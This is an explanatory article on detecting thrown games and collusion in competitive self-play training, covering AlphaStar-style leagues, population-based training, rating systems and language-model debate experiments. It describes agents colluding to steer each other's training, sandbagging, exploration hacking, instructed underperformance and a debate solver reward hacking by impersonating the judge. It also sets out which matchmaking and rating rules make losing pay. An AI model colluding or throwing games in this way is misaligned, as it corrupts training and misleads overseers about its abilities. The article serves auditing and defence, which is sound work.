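# Detecting thrown games and collusion in competitive self-play training

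## How competitive self-play training works and what counts as a thrown game

In competitive self-play, an artificial intelligence (AI) agent learns a game by playing against copies of itself, earlier versions of itself, or other agents that are learning at the same time. The method goes back at least to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that IBM researchers developed in 1992, and it later produced superhuman programs for Go and chess, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019). More recently, researchers have used it on language models. It needs no human teacher because the results of the games supply the feedback. But if an agent loses on purpose, or if two agents take turns losing to each other, training reinforces the wrong moves and the win rates no longer measure strength.

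### Learning from wins and losses

In tic-tac-toe, an agent's *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes (the marks on a three-by-three grid) into a probability for each legal move. The agent draws each move at random according to those probabilities. When the game ends, it receives a *reward*, which *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte et al., 2024) sets at +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Such a game is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses.

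Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that moves which came before good results become more likely. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, write the adjustment after a batch of N games as

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(R_i - b_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

R is the result of a game, b is the agent's expected result, and the last term is the direction to change the network's weights θ to make that game's moves more probable. The update makes those moves more likely if the agent did better than expected and less likely if it did worse.

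*Alpha-Kitten* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) gives an example from Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. An agent plays 16 games against one opponent and wins 10. After rescaling, each win has a weight of +0.78 and each loss −1.29. Each loss weighs more because the agent usually wins this match-up; against an opponent that usually beat it, each win would weigh more. Every move in a game gets the same weight, so training makes a good move in a lost game less likely, along with the blunder that lost it. Other algorithms add a *value estimate*, the agent's running prediction of how likely it is to win, and credit each move according to whether it raised or lowered that prediction.

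In the simplest form of self-play, one policy plays both sides of the game. Li and colleagues compute the adjustment for each side separately because the two sides' rewards always add up to zero. Since the total is zero whether or not both sides tried to win, it can't be used to detect a thrown game. An auditor has to look at who lost to whom, and under what conditions.

### AlphaStar's league

An agent that plays only its latest copy can run in a *cycle*, for example switching from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without getting any better. DeepMind met this problem in StarCraft II, a war game in which each player commands up to hundreds of units and sees only part of what the opponent is doing. In 2019 it solved the problem with a *league*, a stored population of current and past agents that play one another throughout training. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent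 reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the procedure.

Networks first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. Twelve agents started from those networks and then learned from match results. At intervals the system saved a copy of an agent with its weights frozen, called a *checkpoint*, which stayed in the league as an opponent that never changed. Over 44 days the league grew to almost 900 players. A central coordinator, the *matchmaker*, chose who would play whom and kept a *payoff matrix*, a table of estimated win rates between players.

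Suppose agent A needs an opponent. The matchmaker picks candidate B with probability

$$P(B) = \frac{f(w_B)}{\sum_{C} f(w_C)}, \qquad f(w) = (1-w)^p$$

where w is A's win rate against a given candidate, the sum runs over all candidates, and p is a positive number that sets how strongly the choice leans toward hard opponents. Take three candidates that A beats in 90%, 50% and 20% of games, and let p be 2. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. The hardest candidate therefore gets 71% of A's games, the even one 28% and the easiest about 1%. A candidate that A always beats gets none. Vinyals and colleagues chose this rule because they wanted an agent that could beat everyone in the league, and a good average can hide one opponent that wins every time. For main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling they used f(w) = w(1 − w) instead, which favours opponents of about equal strength.

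The twelve agents had three different jobs:

| Type of agent | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Return to the human-imitation weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (3) | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players, weighted by the formula; 15% past main players it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter (3) | Current main agents, or their older checkpoints when it wins less than 20% of games | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After each copy |
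| League exploiter (6) | Past players, weighted by the formula | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance after each copy |

The main agents are the ones DeepMind wanted to keep. An *exploiter* is trained to find weaknesses. Main exploiters are trained to find them in the main agents, and league exploiters to find strategies that no agent in the league can beat. DeepMind's reasoning was that "playing to win is insufficient", and it compared exploiters to friends who help a player practise against particular strategies.

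Later teams have kept the design and varied the mix of opponents. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, rebuilt the league with far less computing power, found that its agents showed too little strategic variety within five days, and added new kinds of exploiter. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a racing agent faces its own past checkpoints 75% of the time and one of 20 fixed policies the rest of the time. When matchmaking relies on win rates, an agent's losses change which opponents it faces later, and this is one way it might benefit from losing.

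### Population-based training

Unlike a league, which keeps its old players, population-based training replaces weak agents with altered copies of strong ones. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a way to tune *hyperparameters*, the settings that govern how a network learns, such as the size of each learning step. Many agents train in parallel. In one version, the algorithm periodically ranks them by their average reward over the last ten episodes. An agent in the bottom 20% copies the weights and settings of a random agent from the top 20%, multiplies each setting by 1.2 or 0.8, and continues training. Jaderberg and colleagues noticed that agents that got lucky while exploring spread quickly through the population, which they considered a benefit. But agents that won because their opponents threw games would spread just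 as quickly.

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) applied the method to agents that played against one another, which none of the 2017 experiments had done. They trained 30 agents together on a capture-the-flag video game, estimated each agent's skill from match results with Elo ratings (the system used in chess), and tended to match agents of similar skill. Periodically, the algorithm used the ratings to estimate which of two agents would win, and the weaker one copied the stronger one's policy and settings, with occasional random changes of 20%.

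This raises the *stakes* of a game, meaning how much one result affects whether the training process keeps an agent, copies it or matches it differently. It also makes these outcomes depend partly on the agent's opponents. A cooperating opponent could in principle keep a weak agent in training by losing a few well-timed games to it.

Each capture-the-flag agent learned from an internal reward, a private table of points for events such as capturing a flag, rather than directly from winning. Training replaced weaker agents with copies of stronger ones, which gradually tuned these tables toward winning. An agent whose table rewarded something else would keep pursuing it until a stronger agent replaced it. The assumption that every agent tries to win therefore held for the population over time, but only loosely for any individual agent.

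### Self-play with language models

With language models, the moves are pieces of text. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a single model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a negotiation game to improve its general reasoning. The average score of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on eight reasoning tests rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Li and colleagues expanded the set of such games to 336 machine-checked variants.

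Safety researchers use the same idea with unequal roles. In Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, one model alternates between an attacker, which writes prompts meant to draw out a harmful answer or a needless refusal, and a defender, which answers them. The game reward is zero-sum. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses two separate models, each with its own reward, so one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. Debate training adds a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model judging by casting eight votes. If the solver won six votes, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

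In a two-player zero-sum game, collusion cannot raise both players' rewards at once. An agent that benefits from throwing such a game must benefit outside it, for example through a later win in return or an easier schedule. If the game is not zero-sum, two players can both gain by colluding within a single game.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to play both a challenger, which writes difficult requests, and a solver, which answers them. In some runs the play degenerated, and with one scoring model the solver began answering most requests in Python code. Kuba and colleagues fixed this by adding a quality score to both players' rewards. This changed the game from one with opposed rewards to one in which both players gain from exchanges that score well for quality. Because one network plays both roles, any collusion would be a learned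 behavior of that network rather than an agreement between two agents.

### Thrown games, traded wins and arranged draws

A *thrown game* is one that an agent loses but would probably have won against another opponent of similar strength, or with different stakes. In *win trading*, two or more agents take turns losing to each other. In an *arranged draw*, both sides steer toward a draw when at least one of them could have played for a win. *Collusion* is the wider term for coordination between supposed opponents that defeats the purpose of the contest. It would include a debate critic that keeps quiet about errors in return for easy wins later. An agent can also throw a game without the opponent's help.

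Most losses and draws have innocent explanations. Policies choose moves partly at random, and in a game like Exploding Kittens either player can lose through bad luck with the cards, so a single defeat is very weak evidence of a thrown game. Honest draws can also be common. In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026), about 41% of the duels between language models on mathematics problems were draws.

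A weak agent loses to most opponents whatever the stakes. But an agent can also be weak against only some opponents, which looks suspicious. Ananda Kumar trained some agents partly against fixed outside opponents. These agents were the hardest to beat for every outsider tested, including two language models, yet they averaged only 17.7th of 20 in a playoff against the other trained agents. Someone who saw only those results might suspect them of deliberately going easy on the other trained agents. A simpler explanation is that they had spent part of their training on a different kind of opponent.

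A main exploiter may also look odd, beating a main agent easily and losing to almost every other opponent, because it was trained only to beat main agents. It still tries to win every game it plays, and the people running the league approved its narrowness in advance. It also becomes much weaker suddenly when the system resets it to its starting weights, so an auditor needs the record of those resets before interpreting a sharp drop in its results.

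A human player throws a game by losing it intentionally, but intent is hard to establish in a trained network. A StarCraft agent doesn't state its intentions, and training could produce a policy that reliably loses to one opponent without containing anything that corresponds to a plan. Language models often write out their reasoning, which can help, but that reasoning may be missing when an auditor needs it. In the SPIRAL experiments, Liu and colleagues found that unless they kept a separate expected result for each role, the model stopped reasoning after about 200 training steps and produced empty thinking traces. If the definition of a thrown game required a written statement of intent, no game that model played with empty traces could count as thrown.

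It is better to define a thrown game by the network's behaviour than by what is going on inside it. Suppose checkpoint A beats checkpoint B in 70% of games when nothing depends on the result, but in only 40% when a loss by A would save B from replacement. The rules, seats and weights are the same in both cases. If the gap persists over enough games, A is throwing some of them. It may be impossible to tell which ones, because A would have lost 30% anyway.

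Changing the opponent gives weaker evidence of a thrown game than changing the stakes. Agent A may lose to B and beat an equally rated C only because A plays worse against B's style. Ananda Kumar found that in 15% of the trios drawn from the 20 best agents, each agent beat one of the other two and lost to the other.

A frozen policy can respond to a game's stakes only if its input contains some sign of them. A tic-tac-toe network whose only input is the grid cannot detect that a game decides its survival, though it might still recognise a partner from an unusual opening. A language model's prompt, however, can describe the stakes.

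The behavioural definition can produce both false positives and false negatives. Unfamiliar wording about stakes might confuse a language model and make it play worse for no strategic reason, and the definition would then count honest losses as thrown. The definition would also miss an agent that plays below its ability in every game, whatever the opponent or stakes. Results alone can't distinguish this *sandbagging* from weakness, because the agent's play doesn't differ between conditions.

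## What a thrown game does to the learning agents

Training reinforces whatever came before a win, so a thrown game affects how both players learn, and agents might be able to use this to steer each other's training. In simple cases, training should remove the habit of throwing games before it does much harm, because losing reduces reward. This is the main argument against the worry, but it can fail in some cases an auditor might encounter.

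### Agreeing on who wins

The concern that thrown games could stall learning predates modern self-play. *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Pollack and Blair, 1998) describes a backgammon network trained with a simple procedure. The current champion played a slightly altered copy of itself, and if the copy won three games out of four, Pollack and Blair moved the champion's weights 5% of the way toward the copy's. Under this rule, a champion that splits its games evenly with every challenger never changes. Pollack and Blair pointed out that two players could reach such a standstill, which they called a *mediocre stable state*, by playing for draws or by taking turns to throw games with a few bad early moves.

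Players can collude without either of them planning it. Blair and Pollack, in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, described collusion as an equilibrium of the learning process, in which each player's habits reward the other's, so neither changes. They thought the dice made traded wins unlikely in backgammon. When their trained network played itself, each side's chance of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85% while the opposing pieces could still hit or block one another. A few bad early moves therefore can't guarantee a loss. A deliberate blunder should be a more reliable way to lose in a game without dice, such as chess.

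In *Gradient hacking*, Richard Ngo considered agents that know something about how training will change them. He suggested that even in a zero-sum game, such agents could decide what training reinforces by agreeing in advance who wins each episode. He later named this multi-agent credit hacking, after *credit assignment*, the step in which a training algorithm determines which actions led to a reward.

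Suppose agent A plays an aggressive style and a cautious style equally well. If agent B throws the game whenever A plays aggressively, and tries to win whenever A plays cautiously, training will make A more aggressive, so B has chosen what A learns. If B threw games at random instead, A would win those games with either style. The thrown games would add noise and slow A's learning, but on average they wouldn't push A toward one style. So losses that depend on what the opponent did are more worrying than the same number scattered at random.

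Ngo gave this idea one sentence in a list of examples, and he had doubts about the whole category. He noted that collusion between agents is a very broad strategy that isn't limited to training. He also thought that effects of this kind might fade over a long training run, though they could still last until deployment.

No real league run is known to have produced deliberate throwing. The evidence about throwing comes from arguments, calculations, and experiments on models that researchers instructed or trained to underperform. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that throwing doesn't happen, because an agent that throws games can have the same win rates as one that plays badly.

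### How learning works against throwing

Take an agent that throws a certain kind of game with probability q. A thrown game scores −1, and honest games against an equal opponent average 0, so the agent's average reward is −q. Assume that the network controls q through a single adjustable number φ, its throwing tendency, with q = 1/(1 + e^(−φ)). A higher φ means more throwing. On average, reinforcement learning moves φ in proportion to the slope of the average reward:

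$$\frac{d(-q)}{d\varphi} = -q(1-q)$$

The minus sign means that training always pushes toward honest play. The agent's expected result is −q, so a thrown game scores 1 − q less than expected and training makes throwing less likely. An honest game scores q more than expected on average, and training makes honest play more likely. The push is strongest when the agent often does both, because training can then compare them:

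| Share of games thrown (q) | Average push on the throwing tendency |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 0 |

At q = 1, every game scores the expected −1, and there is no honest game to learn from. Just below q = 1, correction is slow. If each update moves φ by a tenth of the push, an agent that throws 90% of these games needs about 130 updates to get down to 50%, and one that throws 99% needs about 1,080.

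For most agents, this is a good reason to doubt Ngo's scenario. A habit that first appears during training starts out rare. Training pushes only weakly against a rare habit, but it never favors the habit, so the habit shouldn't grow unless something offsets that push. For the scenario to occur, the agent would have to throw nearly every such game from the beginning, or gain something outside the single game, such as an easier schedule.

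The same calculation applies to B in the example above. Suppose A plays aggressively half the time and B throws half of those games. Training then pushes A toward aggression and B away from throwing with equal strength, 0.125. B's throwing therefore steers A while training weakens B's habit of throwing. The problem is worse if B throws nearly all of those games, because its habit then fades much more slowly than A's style changes.

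A real network has many weights, and Ngo's argument about a related idea, in which a model manipulates gradient descent itself, suggests that this could matter. He argued that if the decision to do worse comes from general reasoning and knowledge of the world, the weights behind it may be robust. Training might then change the behaviour the model is trying to change well before it removes the decision. A calculation with one weight can't settle whether this would happen with thrown games.

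It also holds only if the agent is still learning. A frozen checkpoint receives no updates, so if it was throwing games when saved, it will keep throwing them for as long as it stays in the league.

### When one network plays both sides

In many language-model experiments, one network plays both sides of a zero-sum game. If the training is properly built, the updates from the win and the loss don't cancel, so throwing a game still carries a penalty for the network.

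Suppose the network plays both seats and throws independently in each with probability q. If only one seat throws, that seat loses. If both throw or neither does, the result averages 0. A seat therefore scores −(1 − q) on average when it throws and +q when it plays honestly. Throwing always scores 1 less, so each seat pushes the throwing tendency by −q(1 − q). Because the seats share the same weights, their pushes add up to −2q(1 − q), which is double the correction from one seat and equals −0.5 when q is 0.5.

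The training code credits each seat's moves with that seat's own result and treats the other seat as part of the environment. Liu and colleagues used an update of this form in SPIRAL, where the expected result for each role is a running average of that role's past results in the game. If a network always threw as second player, its expected result would drift to −1 in that seat and +1 in the other, and it would soon learn nothing from wins and losses in either seat. These averages are easy to log, and a value near −1 in a game known to be balanced would be a reason to investigate.

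Li and colleagues also subtract from the game's result a fixed estimate of how good each position was for the player about to move. A loss from a winning position then counts more heavily against the move made there than a loss from a hopeless one. This doesn't change the average update, but it can make individual games more informative about where a player went wrong.

The pushes do cancel in one faulty design, which Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, analysed. Their model reads a table of payoffs and writes a strategy for both players in a single answer. Suppose the training code scores that answer once as the row player, with reward r, and once as the column player, with reward −r, and then rescales all the rewards together by their spread σ. The contribution of an answer y is

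$$\left(\frac{r}{\sigma} - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = 0$$

This is zero for every answer, not just on average, so neither winning nor losing changes the network under this design. The proof doesn't apply when the two players are separate copies or when the code rescales each role's rewards separately. But it gives an auditor reason to check whether losses change the network at all before suspecting collusion.

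### Five stages at which correction can fail

In 2026 Brown, Kirch and colleagues divided the direct way in which reinforcement learning removes an unwanted behaviour into five stages. The behaviour can survive if any one of them fails, and a stage can fail through an ordinary flaw in the training setup, without any strategy on the agent's part. Their main concern was *exploration hacking*, in which an agent chooses what it tries during training in order to steer how training changes it. The stages apply to thrown games as follows:

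| Stage | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Training includes games that the agent would throw | The matchmaker rarely picks the opponent concerned |
| Execution failure | The agent sometimes plays such a game honestly, or throws it badly | The agent throws every time, as at q = 1 |
| Reward change | The slip changes the agent's reward | A judge doesn't notice the difference, or the agent would have lost anyway |
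| Policy update | The algorithm turns that change in reward into a change in the weights | The rewards cancel, or a long game hides which moves mattered |
| Generalisation | The change carries over to other games that the agent would throw | The agent improves only in the games that training sampled |

A league's matchmaker can give training more games from which to correct an agent that throws games. In the earlier example of AlphaStar's formula, agent A played only about 1% of its games against the opponent it beat 90% of the time. If A threw so many of those games that its win rate fell to 20%, the matchmaker would raise that opponent's share of A's games to about 42%.

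Brown and colleagues saw two opposing effects in self-play. Copies of one network may collude easily because they are alike and may share the same goals. But in a zero-sum game, a player that stops colluding usually gains reward at once, so each side has a strong reason to defect. The researchers therefore expected the outcome to depend greatly on whether the players ever fail to collude. The same condition matters in the calculation above, because training can correct an agent only if it sometimes plays honestly.

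A drop in visible misbehaviour may not mean that the agents are colluding less. When a judge penalises clumsy collusion, training may teach the agents to collude less clumsily. An auditor who sees fewer obvious signs of thrown games still needs to check whether the agents' results have improved.

### Debaters told to underperform

The five stages came from two experiments on AI debate, in which a judge decides between a proposer and its critic. Brown, Kirch and colleagues built on *Exploration Hacking* (2026), in which Jang, Falck and colleagues fine-tuned language models to resist training by underperforming.

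One experiment isolated the effect of the judge. A fixed model answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and lied on half of them. The researchers first trained a small critic, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to accept all of this model's claims about health. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the critic for correct verdicts. When the critic accepted a lie about health, the judge penalised it only with probability c. The average penalty for accepting such a lie was therefore c, and the push in the earlier calculation shrinks to −cq(1 − q).

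With a judge that penalised every accepted lie, a critic initially trained to defer went from detecting 8% of health lies to about 74% over 6,380 steps, and was still improving. A critic without that initial training had levelled off near 90%. The gap widened as the judge became weaker, but a weaker judge also makes the reward noisier, and this experiment couldn't separate the two effects. Only the critic was learning, so this wasn't self-play, but the result suggests that a habit of letting an opponent's errors pass can be slow to disappear even under a perfect judge.

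The other experiment used self-play with zero-sum rewards, and one network, Qwen3-30B-A3B, played both the proposer and the critic. The researchers first fine-tuned it to answer MMLU questions wrongly on every topic. They then ran reinforcement learning for 256 steps of 128 debates each, or about 32,800 debates. Throughout this phase, they prompted both debaters to keep underperforming on health questions and to answer normally on everything else. About 14% of the debates, roughly 4,600, were on health questions. The judges ranged from a rule that checked for the correct answer to Qwen3 models of several sizes.

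The proposer's accuracy recovered toward the model's level before it learned to answer wrongly, but much more slowly on health questions than on other topics. Longer debates reduced the recovery slightly on other topics and considerably more on health.

Accuracy on health questions still lagged, although the debaters' collusion was mostly clumsy. Brown and colleagues at first considered successful collusion as the explanation, because every extra round gave the debaters another chance to settle on the same wrong answer. But the debaters agreed with each other less often on health questions than on the rest. In the transcripts, they often revealed why they were choosing a wrong answer, and the judges noticed and penalised them. They also followed the instruction less as training went on.

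The researchers found the cause by changing the mix of training questions:

| Training questions | Instruction to underperform on health | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 14% health | Yes | Health accuracy recovered much more slowly than the rest |
| Half health | Yes | Both recovered at the same rate |
| No health | Yes | Health accuracy barely improved |
| No health | No | Improvement carried over to health almost perfectly |

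The instruction had stopped learning from transferring between topics, which Brown and colleagues call *generalisation splitting*. Health accuracy recovered slowly mainly because the model could learn only from the few health questions. Their intuitive explanation is that the model begins its answer to a health question by reasoning about the instruction, and it hasn't yet learned to answer correctly after that kind of text. Telling the model to write a haiku before answering health questions didn't have the same effect, so an unusual opening wasn't enough to cause it.

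The counterpart in a league would be an agent that stops throwing games to opponents it meets often but still throws them to one it rarely meets. Its overall results would improve while its payoff matrix entry for that opponent stayed low. The agent would be losing reward in every thrown game and wouldn't have played that opponent enough to learn to stop. An auditor who saw the low entry might instead suspect a skilful, well-hidden arrangement.

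This evidence comes from one fairly small model answering multiple-choice questions under instructions that the researchers wrote themselves. They say they haven't explored every explanation and that generalisation splitting may turn out not to be the best one. The diagnosis also took them a long time even though they knew which questions to look at, which an auditor of a real league wouldn't know.

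### Debates in which training restored the effort to win

Kenton and colleagues were more successful at training away an instruction to lose. In one version of their mathematics debates, they told the solver to give wrong answers, and the critic to defend wrong solutions and attack correct ones. A critic that successfully defends a wrong solution loses the debate, so this was in part an instruction to throw games. Early in training, the critic often missed obvious errors or conceded to flawed mathematics.

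Training brought the solver's accuracy back to about the same peak as in normal runs, even when both players had misleading instructions. By then the solver was ignoring its instruction and solving the problems. The critic was still inventing errors and bluffing, and the judge, which the researchers had weakened for this test, often believed it. These results fit the calculation, since wrong answers lowered the solver's reward and bluffing won debates for the critic.

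One likely reason the instruction faded here, but had a lasting effect in the experiment by Brown and colleagues, is that it covered every problem, so the solver didn't have to transfer what it had learned between topics. The two teams also used different models and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive. Kenton and colleagues describe prompting as a relatively mild test and leave learned misbehaviour to later work.

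Their main result is that a solver became more accurate when it trained against an opponent that tried to win. Training the solver against the judge alone led to *reward hacking*, in which the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Thirty percent of the way through that training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. In debate, which adds a critic to the game, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that and the judge-only peak.

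The benefit depended on the details of the game. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate because the judge favoured long criticisms. Early trials that allowed draws or used a critic that wasn't learning did as well as the judge alone or worse.

In a summary of this work, Kenton and colleagues say that even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. Models that were already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They plan to start with models that don't collude and train them so that small steps toward collusion don't increase their reward. This matches the case where q is small, in which training pushes the agents only weakly, but always toward honest play.

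### Guarantees about exploration

To rule out collusion, a developer would need to know that training hadn't stopped at a poor solution. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a possible argument for this. The argument relies on the claim that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could noticeably improve its expected reward by switching to another policy.

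A flat learning curve isn't enough to show this. The agent at q = 1 has one too, because nothing is pushing it to change, yet it could raise its average score from −1 to 0 by playing honestly. The paper therefore calls for *exploration guarantees*, meaning evidence that the system has exhausted the options that lead to high reward. A critic that keeps quiet about a flaw it has found would earn more by pointing it out, and a thorough enough search should find that option.

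The paper leaves open how to obtain robust guarantees of this kind, which it calls "a major gap" in its argument. The value of a guarantee would also depend on the reward. If the judge is easy to fool, more exploration could lead the agents to better ways of fooling it.

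## Finding where a training setup makes losing pay

An agent that throws a two-player zero-sum game gives up reward in that game, so any benefit has to come later. An auditor can look for such benefits before reading any match records, because the training code contains most of the rules that create them. This means listing everything that a result changes after the game ends, such as who an agent plays next and whether it stays in training.

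A later benefit can shape behaviour only if something in training responds to it. The basic update credits each move with the result of its own game, so it can't reinforce a loss for bringing an easier opponent later. Population-based training can, because it copies the weights of successful agents as well as their settings. According to *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), this lets it select directly for weights that change the inputs an agent later receives. Weights that make an agent lose in ways that bring easier opponents could therefore spread, even if no update rewarded those losses. A language model that can read about its own training might also act on a later benefit, because it can reason about one.

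### Losing to change the schedule

Suppose a league uses AlphaStar's matchmaking rule, which gives each opponent a weight of (1 − w)², where w is the learner's win rate against that opponent. The learner wins 50% of its games against B, 70% against C and 90% against D. B then throws games until the learner beats it 90% of the time.

| Opponent | Win rate before | Weight | Share of games | Win rate after | Weight | Share of games |
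|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 50% | 0.25 | 71% | 90% | 0.01 | 9% |
| C | 70% | 0.09 | 26% | 70% | 0.09 | 82% |
| D | 90% | 0.01 | 3% | 90% | 0.01 | 9% |

To get there, B has to throw four games in five. The learner now meets honest play from B in under 2% of its games, compared with 71% before. If B is the only opponent that can exploit a weakness, such as a base the learner leaves undefended early on, the learner now gets almost no training to fix it. Its overall win rate has risen from 56% to 74%, so it appears to be improving.

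The damage depends on the matchmaking rule. Under AlphaStar's other formula, w(1 − w), B's share of games would fall from 45% to 23%. If the matchmaker picked opponents at random, B's share would stay at a third, but four-fifths of B's games would still be thrown. Keeping a copy of B from before it started throwing helps much more than changing the rule. The learner still wins only 50% of its games against that copy, so under the first rule the copy takes 69% of the games and training continues to expose the weakness. In a league that keeps old checkpoints, a weakness would stay hidden only if every stored player that can exploit it threw its games.

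B pays for all this with its own losses, so training pushes it back toward honest play unless it is a frozen checkpoint.

### Thresholds, survival and copying

A fixed threshold can give an agent a reason to lose if crossing it triggers something the agent is better off avoiding. Under AlphaStar's reset rule for main exploiters, for example, an exploiter that held its win rate against one main agent at 65%, just under the 70% threshold, would have kept its current weights until the step limit. It could also have kept facing older checkpoints by staying below the 20% threshold. Nobody has reported exploiters playing to these thresholds, and their reward gave them no incentive to. But an auditor should record every such threshold so that statistical tests can later check whether results bunch on one side of it.

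Tournament formats in sport can also give competitors a reason to lose. At the 2012 Olympics, four women's badminton pairs that had already qualified for the knockout stage tried to lose so they would avoid stronger opponents in the quarter-finals, and the organisers disqualified them. At the 1982 football World Cup, a narrow West German win over Austria sent both teams through at Algeria's expense. Organisers have since scheduled the last matches in each group at the same time. *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?* (Ding, Li and Wang, 2026) uses both cases to motivate the mathematical question of whether a rule for picking the winner of a round-robin tournament can remove the reason to lose.

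A selection rule can prevent a team acting alone from gaining by losing. A rule is *monotone* if a team can never raise its own chance of being picked by losing a match, and many simple rules have this property. But any rule that always picks an unbeaten team when there is one lets some pair of teams raise their combined chance of being picked by at least 1/3. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The three teams' chances of being picked add up to 1, so some pair has a combined chance of at most 2/3. If that pair reverses the result of its own match, one of the two becomes unbeaten and is certain to be picked.

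Rules that pick the team with the most wins are much worse. Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg (2016) found in *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* that all such rules are as manipulable as a rule can be. Suppose seven teams have three wins each and a random draw breaks the tie. Any two of them have a combined 2/7 chance of taking the title. If the winner of their match had thrown it instead, the other team would have four wins and take the title outright. With 101 teams tied in the same way, throwing one match would raise the pair's chance from about 2% to 100%.

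Population-based training comes close to this when it ranks agents by average reward in games against one another. A safer rule is Randomized Death Match, which repeatedly draws two surviving teams at random and eliminates the one that lost their recorded match. Under this rule, two teams that fix their match can raise their combined chance of winning the tournament by at most about 33 percentage points, the lowest limit possible. Ding and colleagues proved that fixing the match also never multiplies that chance by more than 1.5. They designed another rule under which the partner gains at most three times what the thrower gives up. That would deter a thrower that values its partner's success at less than a third of its own, but not two copies of one network if either copy's survival served both equally well. These theorems assume one result per pair and a single winner, so they are only a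 guide to a league with noisy win rates and many survivors.

### Ratings that reward losing

Glicko-2, a successor to the Elo system, tracks each player's *volatility*, an estimate of how much their performances vary. Higher volatility makes later rating changes larger. TopCoder, a programming-contest site, has a similar term in its rating system. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (Ebtekar and Liu, 2021) explains that a player can "farm" volatility by alternating very strong and very weak performances. When the player then competes honestly, the enlarged gains eventually lift the rating above what honest play throughout would have produced. Players found this exploit in TopCoder contests and in the video game Pokémon Go.

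Ebtekar and Liu designed a system called Elo-MMR and proved that it never rewards a player for doing worse. In simplified form, the system first estimates how well a player performed in a contest by finding the level p that satisfies

$$\sum_j F_j(p) = W$$

where W is the number of opponents the player beat and F_j(p) is the chance that a performance at level p beats opponent j. The left side rises with p, so beating one more opponent always raises the estimate. The second step of the proof shows that the current rating rises with every past performance. This works because the system lets old results fade at a rate that doesn't depend on how good they were. A higher rating also raises the next contest's estimate, so an early improvement carries through to all later ratings. Elo-MMR still makes larger changes for inconsistent players, but they can't profit from being inconsistent.

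The proof holds the other players' rankings and ratings fixed, so it doesn't cover a player who loses to help someone else. Plain Elo doesn't rule this out either. With a typical step size of 32, an agent gains 16 points for beating an equal and about 29 for beating an opponent rated 400 points higher. A strong agent could raise a weak partner's rating quickly by losing to it, and in the capture-the-flag experiment those ratings helped decide which agent copied the other. Elo-MMR limits how far one contest can move a rating, which slows this. No rating formula can help if the matchmaker gives low-rated agents easier games and an agent benefits from them.

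### Three or more players

With three players, two can gain at the third's expense in a single game. If three equally strong players compete for a prize of 3 points, each averages 1 point. If two of them ensure the third never wins, they average 1.5 each. A player that can no longer win may also be able to decide which of the others does. That choice doesn't affect its own score, so training no longer discourages it from throwing the game.

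A round-robin tournament has the same structure even if every match has only two players. Programmers exploited this in 2004, in a revival of a contest based on the prisoner's dilemma. In each round of that game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each pair plays many rounds, and the player with the highest total score across all opponents wins. The best-known strategy, tit for tat, cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

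A group at the University of Southampton entered four teams of 28 programs each, 112 of the tournament's 223 entries. The rules invited multiple entries. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, describe how the teams worked. The programs had no separate way to communicate, so each opened with a prearranged sequence of moves that its teammates could recognise. Because the organisers also ran a version in which moves sometimes went wrong at random, the programs used an error-correcting code that stayed readable if one move in seven was wrong. An ordinary member that recognised its team leader cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected, giving the leader 5 points a round. Members defected against outsiders, which held down rival scores.

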